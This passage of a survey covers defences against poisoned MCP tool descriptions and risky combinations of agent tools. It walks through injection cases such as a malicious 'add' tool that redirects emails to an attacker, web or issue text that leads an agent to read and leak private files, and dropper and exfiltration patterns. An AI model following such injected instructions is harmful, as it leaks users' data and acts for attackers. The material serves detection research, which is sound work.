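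Even then, the text may affect only some requests. *Think Twice Before You Act* tested attacks in which the poisoned text told the agent to call a sensitive tool before using the poisoned one. Poisoning about 40 percent of the tools, chosen from the least used, led GPT-4o-mini to carry out the attacker's action in about 10 percent of cases. Poisoning four critical, frequently used tools instead, and adding a tool that resembled the target, gave a rate of about 20 percent. A tester who tried only a few requests could easily have missed the effect.

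The agent also completed most of its ordinary tasks under attack, so checking whether the user's task succeeded is a poor substitute for comparing the tool calls.

The result also depends on the model. In *MindGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions, and sorted the agents' calls by whether the poisoned text had changed them. Among the calls they kept, the text had changed about 8 percent of Qwen3-8b's calls, 32 percent when that model's step-by-step reasoning was switched on, and 77 percent of Phi-4's. They selected these calls to test a detector, so the percentages are only a rough guide to how often each model would follow such text.

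The host also affects whether an attack succeeds. Huang and colleagues built 114 malicious servers and tested them in Cursor and Claude Desktop with five models from 2025. One type of attack used a description to make the agent misuse a tool built into the host. It succeeded in 40 to 67 percent of trials in Cursor, depending on the model, and in none in Claude Desktop. Newer models were not reliably safer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted attacks better than Sonnet 4 in Cursor but worse in Claude Desktop, particularly when the instructions came in a tool's result.

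A tester checking one user's agent should therefore use that user's host and model, and repeat the test when either changes. A registry can't do this for every customer, but it could test with a model that easily follows injected instructions. Huang and colleagues did this for Connor's simulated agent, choosing Sonnet 4 because it had been the most susceptible. A positive result from such a test would show that the text can change a call, but not that it would do so for a particular customer.

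### Mock tools

If the test uses the real mail server, a successful attack sends a real email to the attacker. The tester should replace each trusted tool with a mock that has the same name, description and input schema, records the call and returns a prepared reply. The agent reads the same definitions, so the shadowing can still happen, but the mock sends no email. If the test only checks something about the first call, such as the recipient, it can stop once the mock has recorded the arguments.

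The suspect server needs separate precautions because any malicious start-up code runs as soon as the tester launches it, a problem *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) notes in mcp-scan. A tester can launch the server once in a sandbox, save its tool definitions and mock its tools as well. This is enough to test the descriptions, but it leaves out anything the server would have put in its results. It also misses a server that behaves well at first and attacks later. *ChainWatch* (2026) divides attacks on MCP agents into six stages, including a trust-building stage in which the server's behaviour looks harmless and the agent makes no calls across servers.

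Mock replies have to be believable, because an agent that receives an error or an empty reply often improvises. When Huang and colleagues ran Connor on real servers, one agent was supposed to preview code changes without modifying files. The code was missing, so the agent created test files, and Connor raised a false alarm. In another case, an image tool returned empty responses and the agent tried to download the image with a shell command. In a comparison run, a mock that fails in both conditions would add this kind of variation to both and make a real effect harder to see.

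### Connor and a tool's own stated purpose

Connor also runs an agent and looks at its behaviour, but it compares that behaviour with something different. It works through each tool on a server as follows:

1. It checks the command that starts the server for malicious instructions.
2. A language model reads the tool's description and input schema and extracts the tool's stated function, setting aside any injected instructions.
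3. Another prompt turns that function into several user requests in different styles, from direct orders to descriptions of a goal.
4. An agent carries out the requests in a simulated host, which has 13 built-in tools modelled on Cursor's, including file access and a command line.
5. After every step, a model compares the agent's actions, and a summary of the code that ran, with the stated function. It also receives its assessments of the earlier steps, so it can recognise a harmful sequence. It then allows the step, issues a warning or blocks it.

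Huang and colleagues tested Connor on 134 malicious servers and 130 benign ones. It caught 122 of the malicious servers and wrongly flagged two benign ones, for a precision of 98.4 percent and a recall of 91.1 percent. Its F1-score, a kind of average of the two, was 94.6 percent, compared with 86.2 percent for the best of three existing scanners. The language-model calls cost $48.60, or about 18 cents per server.

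These figures depend heavily on servers that the same team built. Connor missed three of the team's 114 malicious servers but nine of the 20 from other researchers. Eight of those nine had aims, such as returning false information, that Huang and colleagues excluded from their definition of an attack. In a separate run on 1,672 servers from public marketplaces, Connor flagged nine, two of which were malicious.

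Connor checks one server at a time. Huang and colleagues limited their dataset to attacks within one server and left attacks between servers to future work, arguing that these largely extend the same mechanism. The attacks do work similarly, since in both cases text enters the context and steers a later call. But the detector may not carry over, because its simulated host has the suspect server's tools and the built-in ones but no other MCP server, and every request is about one of the suspect server's tools.

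Connor would therefore probably miss the redirecting `add`, because Connor's agent would receive requests for sums and would have no `send_email` to misuse. Connor might flag the hidden block as injected text when it extracts the tool's function, but its verdict depends on behaviour, and `add` would behave correctly. Huang and colleagues report similar misses, in which a poisoned description did not take effect during the simulated run.

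Connor can also run as a proxy on a real host, where it follows the user's requests through all the tools. Huang and colleagues expect this to catch attacks that are spread over several tools. Shadowing would still be difficult to judge by a tool's stated purpose, because `send_email` works as described even if the address is the attacker's. Tool-Guard's check fits this case better because it looks for values in a call, such as recipients and account numbers, that come from neither the user's request nor earlier tool results.

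### ShadowBench-MCP and the user's own wording

*ShadowBench-MCP* (Al-Masri and Yang, 2026) also compares an agent's calls under two conditions but, despite its name, does not test shadowing between servers. It defines a shadow invocation as a case in which a reworded request with the same goal leads the agent to choose a riskier sequence of tools. The changed text comes from the user's side, while the tool descriptions stay the same and contain no attack.

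The test used requests for six kinds of work, including patching a vulnerability and exporting financial data. Each kind had an original request and four variants that added pressure, for example to take the fastest path or put off an audit. One model, Qwen3-32b, chose the tools under two sets of instructions, one that stressed efficiency and one that prohibited skipping relevant safety checks. Running each combination twice gave 120 choices and 96 comparisons between an original request and a variant.

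| Instructions to the model | Shadow invocations | Required safety tools skipped, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Be efficient | 14 of 48 (29.2%) | 26.7% |
| Do not skip relevant safety checks | 2 of 48 (4.2%) | 1.7% |

Both rates are for the same model. The drop from 29.2 to 4.2 percent shows the value of explicit safety rules, not how well a detector works. The definition is also debatable, because a user who asks the agent to skip validation has at least partly asked for the riskier route.

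Al-Masri and Yang also tested whether signals available before any tool runs could distinguish the 14 shadow invocations from the other 34 pairs in the efficiency condition. They report the AUC, the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen shadow invocation above a randomly chosen ordinary one (0.5 is chance). The increase in skipped safety tools had the highest AUC, 0.94. A shadow invocation is by definition a route with fewer safeguards, so this signal nearly measures the label itself. Al-Masri and Yang warn against treating the AUC as a threshold ready for deployment.

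Another of their signals, the Jaccard distance between two sets of tools, would be useful in a with-and-without test. It is 1 minus the ratio of shared tools to all tools that appear in either set. If the agent calls a verification tool and a transfer tool when the suspect server is absent, and also calls an email tool when it is connected, the distance is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. In the redirected email experiment, however, the distance is zero because the agent calls `send_email` either way, so a tester has to compare the arguments as well as the tools.

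### Tracing a call back to a description

Comparison runs identify the responsible server by removing it. Wang and colleagues' MindGuard tries to identify the responsible description from a single run by inspecting the model's attention, the numbers that determine how strongly each new token draws on each earlier one. When a poisoned description had changed a call, Wang and colleagues found unusually strong attention to a tool the agent did not use and weak attention to the user's request.

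MindGuard adds up the squares of the attention values between each source, such as one tool's description, and each part of the call. It first filters out tokens that attract attention regardless of their meaning. For each unused tool, it then calculates a ratio:

anomaly ratio = influence of the unused tool ÷ (influence of the user's request + influence of the tool called)

As an invented example, suppose the influence on the recipient in an email call is 0.2 from the user's request, 0.1 from the description of `send_email` and 0.6 from the description of `add`. The ratio for `add` is 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.1) = 2. In a normal call, it might be 0.03 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.03. If the ratio exceeds a threshold, MindGuard flags the call and reports `add` as the source. It calculates separate ratios for the choice of tool and for the arguments, because copying an address from the context produces much stronger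 attention than choosing a tool.

Wang and colleagues tested this on open models from the Qwen, Phi, Mistral and Gemma families. Their main result was an average precision of 94 to 99 percent in distinguishing changed calls from calls made with no poisoned description present. Average precision measures how well a detector ranks the changed calls above the others. In a harder test, the agent made the unchanged calls with a poisoned description in its context, so the detector had to recognise the effect of the text and not just its presence. Average precision was then 82 to 98 percent. When MindGuard detected a changed call, it identified the right tool at least 95 percent of the time.

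The method adds less than a second per call and needs no extra model runs, but it requires access to the model's internal values. Companies that run their own models and anyone who runs an open model have that access, but a host that uses a model through an API usually does not.

Under MindGuard's basic rule, too, only the user's request and the called tool's own description should influence a call. This would flag honest instructions, such as a database server's advice to list the tables before running a query. Wang and colleagues describe a refinement that would allow such instructions by using a policy to specify the permitted sources of influence for each call. For example, a policy could let only the user and the file server's tools cause a file to be read, and require an email's recipient to come from the user.

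Strong attention to a description does not prove that it caused the change, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about what attention reveals. A company with access to a model's internals could use MindGuard to flag a suspect description during normal use, then replace it with neutral text and repeat the run a few times to see whether the call changes back.

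## Checking combinations of capabilities

The methods described so far look for wording in one server that influences another server's tools. A scanner can also check what the installed tools could do together, whatever their wording. Suppose a user installs one server that reads local files and another that fetches weather forecasts from the internet. Neither can leak the files alone, because the first can't send data out and the second has no access to private data. But an agent connected to both could read a file and put its contents in a forecast request, which would send them to whoever runs the weather service.

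The check has three steps:

1. The scanner labels each tool with its capabilities, chosen from a fixed list that might include reading files, starting programs and sending data over the network.
2. It merges the labels of all the installed tools into one list, the capability union.
3. It compares the union with a list of forbidden patterns. If the union contains every capability in a pattern, the scanner raises an alert.

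In symbols, let Cap(t) be the labels of tool t and S the installed set {t₁, …, tₙ}:

flag S ⟺ some forbidden pattern P ⊆ Cap(t₁) ∪ … ∪ Cap(tₙ)

In the example, the file tool has the label "file read" and the weather tool has "network out". If the policy forbids that combination, the scanner flags the pair. If the user removes the weather server, the union shrinks to "file read" and the alert disappears. Adding a calculator makes no difference because it has no labels. The scanner labels each tool only once, so a user with 96 tools needs 96 labellings instead of 8,064 comparisons. A scanner called *mception* has a rule of this kind.

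### Older results on combined systems

Computer scientists knew long before AI agents that connecting safe systems can produce an unsafe one. *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2015) gives an example. One system encrypts a confidential message and sends the encrypted text over a public channel. Another encrypts the same message and sends only the key over a public channel. Each system alone keeps the message confidential, but if both use the same key, anyone listening to both channels can read it.

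Daryl McCullough studied the problem in the 1980s for computer systems shared by people with different security clearances. A common requirement for these systems was noninterference, which means that nothing high-clearance users do may affect what low-clearance users see. Engineers usually build large systems in parts, so they want to verify each part separately and know that the whole is secure. According to *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011), McCullough called this hook-up security. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) showed that noninterference does not guarantee hook-up security, because two systems that each satisfy noninterference can violate it when connected. McCullough proposed a different requirement, restrictiveness, which a combined system satisfies if its parts do.

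Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) later proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference still holds when two systems are connected without feedback, meaning that nothing one system passes to the other can come back and influence the first. An agent doesn't meet this condition, because it can use a file's contents in a call to the weather server and then use the answer to decide which file to read next.

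### Spera's capability hypergraph

Spera models such combinations for AI agents with a hypergraph. A hyperedge leads from one set of points to another, unlike an ordinary graph edge, which joins single points, so it can express a rule with several preconditions. In a capability hypergraph, the points are capabilities, and a hyperedge (S, T) means that an agent with every capability in S also gains those in T.

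The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), contains everything the agent can reach from A by applying the rules. To compute it, start with C₀ = A and repeat:

Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ ∪ every T for which some rule (S, T) has S ⊆ Cᵢ

The calculation stops when a round adds nothing new. Spera calls a set safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

His smallest example of two safe sets with an unsafe union has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f. Only f is forbidden, and the only rule is ({u₁, u₂}, {f}). Then:

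- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe.
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, which is safe.
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe.

In the weather example, u₁ is reading files, u₂ is sending data and f is leaking a file. No smaller example exists, because the union needs two different permitted capabilities and the forbidden result must be a third.

Closure can detect more than comparing a union with a list of patterns, because one rule can supply a precondition for another. Suppose one tool reads an encrypted backup (b), another reads the decryption key (k) and a third sends data out (s). An agent with b and k can obtain the readable backup (p), and an agent with p and s can leak it (f), so the rules are ({b, k}, {p}) and ({p, s}, {f}). Applied to {b, k, s}, the rules add p in the first round and f in the second. A scanner that only compares the union with a list of patterns would miss this leak unless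 the list included {b, k, s}.

Spera's algorithm gives each rule a counter of its missing preconditions. When the agent gains a capability, the algorithm lowers the counter of every rule that needs it, and a rule takes effect when its counter reaches zero. The running time grows in proportion to the total size of the rules, so the computation is fast even with many rules.

Spera also looked for rules with several preconditions in 900 recorded sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks. He found at least one in 42.6 percent of the sequences, partly by using an automatic rule to recognise them. These were ordinary tasks, such as combining the results of several searches, so the figure shows that agents often need several capabilities together, but not how often the result is dangerous.

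### What Spera means by "pairwise"

Spera says that his result "cannot arise in pairwise graph models" and that such models cannot detect the danger. He does not claim that a scanner has to look at more than two tools at a time.

Spera's pairwise graph is an ordinary graph in which each edge has one precondition, so an edge from u to v means that having u is enough to gain v. If the agent can reach a capability from two sets combined, it can already reach it from one of those sets alone. Combining two safe sets therefore never produces an unsafe one, so the model can't represent the danger in the weather example, which comes from such a combination.

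A scanner that examines pairs of tools merges the capabilities of both tools and applies rules that may have two preconditions, so it finds f when one tool has u₁ and the other has u₂. Spera's theorem is an argument against models without joint preconditions and against checking each tool alone, but it does not settle whether checking pairs is enough.

### From Android apps to agent skills

Researchers have checked such combinations in phone apps. An Android app that lacks a permission may still benefit from it by exchanging messages with an app that has it. COVERT, which Bagheri, Sadeghi and colleagues described in 2015, analysed how permissions leak between apps in this way. *MR-Droid*, published two years later, spread the analysis over many machines and covered 11,996 apps and 13 million pairs, about 18 percent of the 72 million possible. Most pairs presumably dropped out because the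 analysis worked from the messages that apps can exchange. *MR-Droid* also ranked the risks, and it found colluding app pairs and new attacks in which one app hijacked another's messages.

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026; not the Wang, Zhang and colleagues who built MindGuard) applied this approach to agent skills, which can contain code as well as instructions. Their framework, SkillReact, collected 1,520 of the 5,128 skills listed on ClawHub, a public registry. The rest failed to download, partly because of errors in the collection software.

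SkillReact searches each skill's text and code for signs of eight capabilities and checks the capabilities it finds against ten forbidden patterns. Of the 1,520 skills, 869 each completed a pattern alone. The remaining 651 are "individually safe", which means only that their capability labels do not complete any of the ten patterns. They form 651 × 650 ÷ 2 = 211,575 pairs, of which 47,075 (22.25 percent) complete a pattern together.

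A pair can match several patterns, so the 47,075 pairs produced 78,878 hits. To estimate how many were real, Wang and colleagues drew 20 hits at random for each pattern. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, judged each one, and a person then reviewed all 200. A hit counted as valid if both skills really had the capabilities and the risk was plausible.

| Pattern | Capabilities required | Flagged pairs | Valid hits out of 20 |
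|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | File read, network out | 33,708 | 2 |
| Environment exfiltration | Environment read, network out | 17,808 | 5 |
| Credential theft | Credential access, network out | 13,568 | 5 |
| Lethal trifecta | Credential access, file read, network out | 6,996 | 5 |
| System reconnaissance | System information, network out | 2,968 | 3 |
| Privilege escalation | Environment read, starting programs | 1,176 | 9 |
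| Persistent backdoor | File write, starting programs | 1,022 | 5 |
| Dropper | Network out, file write, starting programs | 797 | 2 |
| Lateral movement | Credential access, network out, starting programs | 779 | 2 |
| Reverse shell | Network in, starting programs | 56 | 1 |

"Environment read" means reading environment variables, which are settings on the user's computer that often include passwords and keys. A dropper is malware that downloads a program and runs it.

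Of the 200 hits, 39 were valid. After weighting each pattern by its share of all the hits, the rate was 18.2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 11.3 to 27.4 percent. The estimate depends heavily on the 20 hits for data exfiltration, which represent 43 percent of the total. If the reviewer had accepted four of them instead of two, the overall rate would have been about 22.5 percent.

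Multiplying 18.2 percent by 22.25 percent gives a projected 4.05 percent of pairs, about 8,600, that carry a real risk. This assumes that when a pair has several hits, they are all valid or all invalid. Without that assumption, Wang and colleagues can give only an upper limit of 6.78 percent, because they estimate about 14,400 valid hits and each risky pair has at least one. The true figure could be lower than 4.05 percent if the valid hits are concentrated in a few pairs.

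The researchers acknowledge as a weakness that the audit had only one reviewer, who saw both models' verdicts before deciding. The two models agreed on 159 hits, judging 16 valid and 143 invalid, and the reviewer never overruled them on these. Their agreement may be a very reliable sign that a verdict is correct, or it may have influenced the reviewer. A second reviewer who did not see the verdicts would help settle this.

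### Errors in the labels

Most of the false alarms come from incorrect labels. SkillReact's patterns match ordinary prose as well as code, so a sentence such as "no API keys needed" can cause a skill to be labeled as having access to credentials. Any web address in the code can count as network access. About 9 percent of the matches behind the flagged pairs were near a negating word, as were 26 percent of the matches for starting programs.

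To measure the noise, Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label 50 of the skills and compared its labels with SkillReact's. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The average was 0.17. Agreement was highest for network access, at 0.50, and was 0.03 for file reading. File reading is one of the two capabilities in the data exfiltration pattern, which accounts for 72 percent of the flagged pairs, so the most common alert depends on a label that agreed with Claude's hardly more often than chance. Claude may also have been wrong in some cases, but a user who receives the alert can't tell which label to believe.

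A false label can also make the pair count miss a risk. If SkillReact wrongly labels a file reader as also having network access, it flags the skill on its own and leaves it out of the 651, so the skill never appears in a pair with a real network tool.

A scanner for MCP servers could label tools from their names, descriptions, input schemas and annotations, but the server's developer writes all of these. An honest developer may leave something out, and an attacker can describe a tool as a text formatter when it also sends data to an outside party. Scanners for Android have more reliable information because apps must declare their permissions in a manifest and the operating system mediates the messages between them. Labelling tools from source code is more reliable than trusting their descriptions, but it requires the code to be available and to match what the server runs.

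### Compliance with no skills installed

A flagged pair has the capabilities needed for an attack, but an agent still has to combine them. Wang and colleagues therefore gave several models the text of flagged skills and directly asked them to download a script and run it. They tested three dropper pairs, three times each per model. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued both commands in all nine runs. Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight runs and refused in the other, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time.

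These results might suggest that the skill pairs were dangerous with some models. To test this, the researchers kept the request the same and changed only the installed skills. They ran this control on six models from other companies, three times each, and counted how often the model's reply complied:

| Installed skills | Complied, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| None | 17 |
| First skill of the dropper pair | 12 |
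| Second skill of the dropper pair | 11 |
| An unrelated pair | 12 |
| The dropper pair | 11 |

The models complied most often when no skills were installed, and no more often with the flagged pair than with an unrelated pair. The request already specified the harmful action, so the models did not need to get the idea from the skills. Wang and colleagues conclude that the installed skills determine which capabilities are available, but whether they are used depends on the model.

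The control shows that the earlier compliance rates are not evidence that flagged pairs lead to attacks, but it does not show that the combinations are harmless. The six models could only reply in text and had no tools, so the control could not test whether an agent needs a second skill's capability to carry out an attack. It also left out the Claude models. When the instructions came from injected text instead of the user, the Claude models attempted the forbidden action in none of 27 trials with short outlines of skills and none of 17 further trials with the instructions hidden in a file.

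The Claude runs also show a problem with using the check in coding agents. The models had a command line, which by itself can read and write files, start programs and connect to the internet, so an agent with an unrestricted command line already has the capabilities for most of the forbidden patterns before the user installs anything. If the scanner includes the host's own tools in the union, installing a skill barely changes the result. If it leaves them out, it warns about capabilities that the agent already has. The check is more informative for a chat application without a command line, or for a host that confines its command line to a sandbox.

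### When checking pairs is enough

Wang and colleagues examined only pairs of skills, which they list as a limitation because a third skill might complete a pattern that no pair completes. For their ten patterns, though, every flagged set of individually safe skills contains a flagged pair.

This is because any set of skills that completes one of the table's three-capability patterns also completes a two-capability pattern. The lethal trifecta includes both capabilities needed for data exfiltration, lateral movement includes those for credential theft, and the dropper includes those for the persistent backdoor. The minimal patterns, which contain no shorter pattern, all have exactly two capabilities.

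Now take any set of individually safe skills that SkillReact would flag:

1. The union of the set contains some minimal pattern {x, y}.
2. At least one skill in the set has x, and at least one has y.
3. No single skill has both, because then SkillReact would have flagged that skill alone.
4. The skill with x and the skill with y are therefore different, and the two together complete the pattern.

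Checking all the pairs therefore finds every unsafe set, whether the user has three skills or 50. The last step of this argument would fail if a minimal pattern had three capabilities, as Willison's original "lethal trifecta" does: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. SkillReact leaves out untrusted content because it treats that as the route by which an attack arrives, not as a capability. If a policy forbade only Willison's full combination, a user could install three servers with one part each, and every pair would pass even though the three together were unsafe.

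Rules that build on one another cause the same problem even if each has only two preconditions. In the encrypted backup example, an agent can do no harm with any two of the three tools, but with all three it can leak the readable backup. Whether checking pairs is enough therefore depends on the minimal unsafe sets of capabilities after applying all the rules. If the largest of these sets has k members, a scanner has to consider groups of up to k tools, since each member may come from a different tool.

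A scanner that takes the union of capabilities across all installed tools does not need to choose a group size, because the union covers groups of every size. For a user with 96 tools, it makes one comparison instead of checking 4,560 pairs or 142,880 groups of three. However, an alert about the whole set does not identify the tools responsible.

SkillReact proposes a two-step checker for new installations. It first compares the union of the skills' capabilities before and after adding the new skill. If the new skill completes a pattern, the checker blocks the installation when the pattern is critical and otherwise warns the user. It then lists each installed skill that completes a pattern with the new one, along with the text or code behind the capability labels. On the full collection, both steps took less than a millisecond per installation.

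The two steps can give different results when a longer pattern is more serious than the pair inside it. Suppose a user has one skill that writes files and another that starts programs. The checker would already have warned about a persistent backdoor, which has high but not critical severity. The user then adds a skill that only connects to the network. The union then contains the dropper pattern, which is critical, so the checker blocks the installation. But the new skill completes no pattern with either old skill alone, so the list of responsible pairs is empty. The checker should also report which skills supply each capability in the pattern.

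### The alarm load for ten skills

The false alarms add up quickly. Suppose a user installs ten skills chosen at random from the 651 individually safe ones. They form 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 pairs. Using SkillReact's rates, the user can expect:

- 45 × 22.25% ≈ 10 flagged pairs
- 45 × 4.05% ≈ 1.8 pairs with a real risk

About eight of the ten alerts would be false. At the upper limit of 6.78 percent instead of the projection, about three pairs would be risky and seven alerts false. Doubling the number of skills to 20 would roughly quadruple the number of pairs to 190, producing about 42 alerts and, at the projected rate, about 8 real risks.

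These are averages, and the alerts will often come in clusters. If three of the ten skills can only send data and four can only read files, those seven skills alone produce 12 alerts. A scanner could replace them with a single message listing the four readers and three senders. The user would then have one decision, such as whether to move the senders into a separate session.

SkillReact compares the union before and after an installation, which produces far fewer alerts because it reports each pattern only once. After the user has accepted one combination of file reading and network access, it doesn't report any further file readers or network tools. This is convenient if the user accepted the risk in general, but the first pair may have involved a trusted company's server and the next one a stranger's.

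People also don't choose skills at random. The dropper pattern case study used a popular Apple Notes skill with more than 31,000 downloads. Of the 62 skills that completed the pattern with it and had usage statistics, only five had 50 or more installations, so probably few people have any of these pairs.

The calculation also assumes that the user has already rejected every skill that completes a pattern alone, which SkillReact finds is 57 percent of the registry. If someone picked ten skills at random from the whole registry, the chance that all ten passed would be about 1 in 5,000. Anyone who keeps a skill with both file access and network access has accepted the data exfiltration pattern, so a warning that two other skills complete it together adds little.

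### Redirected email and the limits of labels

The capability check cannot tell whether a description redirects email. In Invariant Labs' experiment, `send_email` has the label "network out", and `add` has no capabilities. If the user replaces the malicious `add` with an honest one, the labels are the same:

| Installed tools | Union | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `send_email` and an honest `add` | Network out | No alert |
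| `send_email` and the malicious `add` | Network out | No alert |
| The same two with an honest `add`, plus a file reader | File read, network out | Data exfiltration |
| The same two with the malicious `add`, plus a file reader | File read, network out | Data exfiltration |

The attack needs only the mail tool's ability to send, so it doesn't form a forbidden combination. A policy could forbid sending by itself, but then the scanner would flag every mail server. If a file reader is also installed, the scanner raises an alert, but it would raise the same alert for a set with no malicious tools.

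Better labels would not solve this. *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) gives an example with pairs of agents, each made up of a sender and a receiver. A sender of type k only passes the number k to its partner. A receiver of type k does something dangerous only if it receives the number k, so a pair is unsafe only when the types match. All the senders have the same capabilities, and so do all the receivers, so a check of the capability union gives every pair the same verdict. In the email experiment, the text of the malicious `add` corresponds to the matching number.

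A scanner that labels tools by reading their text may still catch a malicious description by accident. SkillReact treats phrases such as "upload data" as signs of network access, so it would label a poisoned `add` tool "network out" if the tool's description contained one. If the user also had a file reader, the scanner would report that the two tools together create a risk of data exfiltration. The user might investigate why an addition tool was involved and find the hidden instructions, but an attacker could avoid the alert by choosing different words.

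The check can still limit the damage from shadowing. If a user responds to the alert about file reading and network access by moving the file server into a separate session, the malicious `add` can still redirect the emails the agent writes, but it can no longer make the agent read private files through that server and attach them.

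## Tracing paths from untrusted content to private data and out

A capability union shows that an agent could read private files and send them out, but not how an attacker would get the agent to do it. The attacker's instructions often reach the model in ordinary content that the agent fetches, such as a web page or an email. Toxic flow analysis includes this entry point by looking for sequences of tool calls in which untrusted content enters the agent's context and the agent then leaks data or causes damage with other tools.

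Invariant Labs (2025) introduced the method in July 2025 as a preview in mcp-scan. According to Snyk's *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025), published the same day, the scanner first builds a flow graph of the possible sequences of tool calls. The graph includes how far the user can trust each tool's content, how sensitive the tool's data is, and whether an agent could use the tool to send data out. The scanner then identifies and scores the sequences that would break security. Neither post gives the scoring formula.

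### Rules TF001 and TF002

Invariant Labs has published two rules of this kind. TF001, the data leak flow, requires three components:

- an untrusted content tool, whose output an attacker may have written, such as a web reader
- a private data tool, such as a file reader
- a public sink, which the agent can use to send information to the attacker or make it public

TF002, the destructive flow, requires an untrusted content tool and a destructive tool, which does something irreversible, such as deleting a file or sending money.

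In symbols, let L(t) be the labels of tool t, with U for untrusted content, P for private data, K for a public sink and D for destructive. For an installed set S:

TF001 ⟺ S contains tools u, p and k with U ∈ L(u), P ∈ L(p) and K ∈ L(k)

TF002 ⟺ S contains tools u and d with U ∈ L(u) and D ∈ L(d)

The tools don't have to be different, because one tool can have several labels.

Suppose a user can choose from four tools: `fetch_page` (U), `read_file` (P), `send_message` (K) and `delete_file` (D). The rules give these results:

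| Installed tools | TF001 | TF002 |
|---|---|---|
| `fetch_page`, `read_file` | No | No |
| `fetch_page`, `send_message` | No | No |
| `read_file`, `send_message` | No | No |
| `fetch_page`, `read_file`, `send_message` | Yes | No |
| `fetch_page`, `delete_file` | No | Yes |

With the first three tools installed, an attack could start when the user asks for a summary of a web page on which an attacker has hidden instructions. The agent calls `fetch_page`, and the instructions enter its context. If the model follows them, it calls `read_file` on a private file and then `send_message` to pass the contents to the attacker. A scanner that applied TF001 to only two of these tools at a time would miss this path.

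SkillReact, the pair checker for agent skills, has no label for untrusted content, so it would flag `read_file` and `send_message` on their own. TF001 raises an alert only if the set also contains a tool that brings in untrusted content, so it should raise fewer alerts given the same labels.

The table depends on rather generous labels. If `fetch_page` accepts any web address, the agent can put a file's contents into an address on the attacker's site, where the attacker can read them in the log. That makes `fetch_page` a public sink as well, so the pair in the first row completes TF001. Similarly, a tool that reads the user's inbox returns both private data and text that strangers wrote.

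### What order and data movement add

The rules as written check only which labels are present, so they amount to a capability union with an extra label for untrusted content. The flow graph adds the order of the calls. If the agent calls each of the three tools once, there are six possible orders:

| Order of calls | Could the web page cause the file to leak? |
|---|---|
| Page, file, message | Yes |
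| File, page, message | Yes, because the file is already in the context |
| Page, message, file | No, the agent has not yet read the file |
| File, message, page | No, the agent has not yet read the instructions |
| Message, page, file | No |
| Message, file, page | No |

The message comes last in both dangerous orders. Invariant Labs' description of TF001 covers only the first order, in which the injected instructions make the agent fetch the data. A scanner that followed the description literally would miss the second, in which the user had asked about the file earlier in the conversation.

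A normal host lets the agent call its tools in any order, so both dangerous sequences are possible and the graph gives the same result as the labels alone. The results can differ when a host restricts the order. If it blocks `read_file` after `fetch_page` in the same conversation, the first sequence becomes impossible but the second doesn't, and a scanner with a graph could report the one that remains. If it instead blocks `send_message` after `fetch_page`, neither sequence is possible. A plain union of the labels would raise the same alert in all three cases.

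A scanner can also rule out paths by checking what kinds of data each tool accepts and returns. The `get_weather` tool takes its location as free text, so an agent could put part of a private file there. If the tool accepted only codes from a short list of cities, each call could leak very little. A tool whose results the host confirms to be numbers cannot deliver written instructions to the agent. The scanner can get some of this information from the input schema, which states the type of each parameter.

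Invariant Labs argues that securing an agent requires considering every possible combination of its tools. For 96 tools, that is about 8 × 10²⁸ combinations, but a single check of all the labels covers them, as with a capability union. There can still be many paths to report. If 10 of the 96 tools fetch untrusted content, eight read private data and five can send data out, TF001 has 10 × 8 × 5 = 400 possible paths. As with SkillReact's pairs, one message listing the tools by label would be more useful than 400 alerts. Snyk's demonstration of Agent Scan uses the `--full-toxic-flows` option, so the ordinary report is probably shorter.

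Toxic flow analysis can also use records of running agents, according to Invariant Labs. These records would show which sequences actually occur, though an attacker could cause a new one.

### Where the labels come from

Neither company has documented how its scanner assigns labels. Agent Scan sends tool names and descriptions to Snyk's service, so the labels probably come mostly from that text.

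*Parasites in the Toolchain*, the study of 1,360 servers, describes its method in much more detail. Its three labels (external ingestion, privacy access and network access) correspond closely to those in TF001. The researchers gave a language model all of a server's tools in one request and asked it to label each tool from its description and input schema. Three reviewers then checked every answer and settled disagreements by majority vote. Measured against the reviewers' labels, the model found 98.0 percent of the risky capabilities, and 85.5 percent of the labels it assigned were correct. The reviewers saw the model's reasoning before deciding, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

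This step labelled 5,666 of the 12,230 tools as potentially risky. The researchers then had an agent in Cursor call these tools, using planted test data where possible, and confirmed that 1,062 could do what their text suggested. A scanner that relied only on the descriptions would therefore have flagged 46 percent of all the tools, over five times as many as the researchers confirmed.

The other 4,604 tools are not all harmless. About 30 percent of the servers required access tokens that the researchers could not easily get, and others depended on complex software or failed to run. A user who has already set up such a server with a working token may well have a harmful tool that the study could not confirm. The checks also took 255 hours of automated analysis and 214 hours of human work, too much for a scanner on a user's machine.

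Some labels depend on facts that are not in any tool description. In the GitHub attack that Invariant Labs uses as its example, an attacker wrote instructions in a public issue (a report filed on a software project), and an agent that read the issue leaked sensitive data from a repository. A tool for reading issues returns untrusted content if strangers can post issues, but in a company's private project only colleagues can. The tool's description is the same in both cases. The scanner would need data on who can write to each source and who can read from each sink.

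### The redirected email and the three honest tools

In the email experiment, `send_email` is a public sink. The malicious `add` returns only a number, so it gets no label. TF001 finds no untrusted content tool or private data tool, and TF002 finds no destructive tool, so neither rule raises an alert even though every email goes to the attacker.

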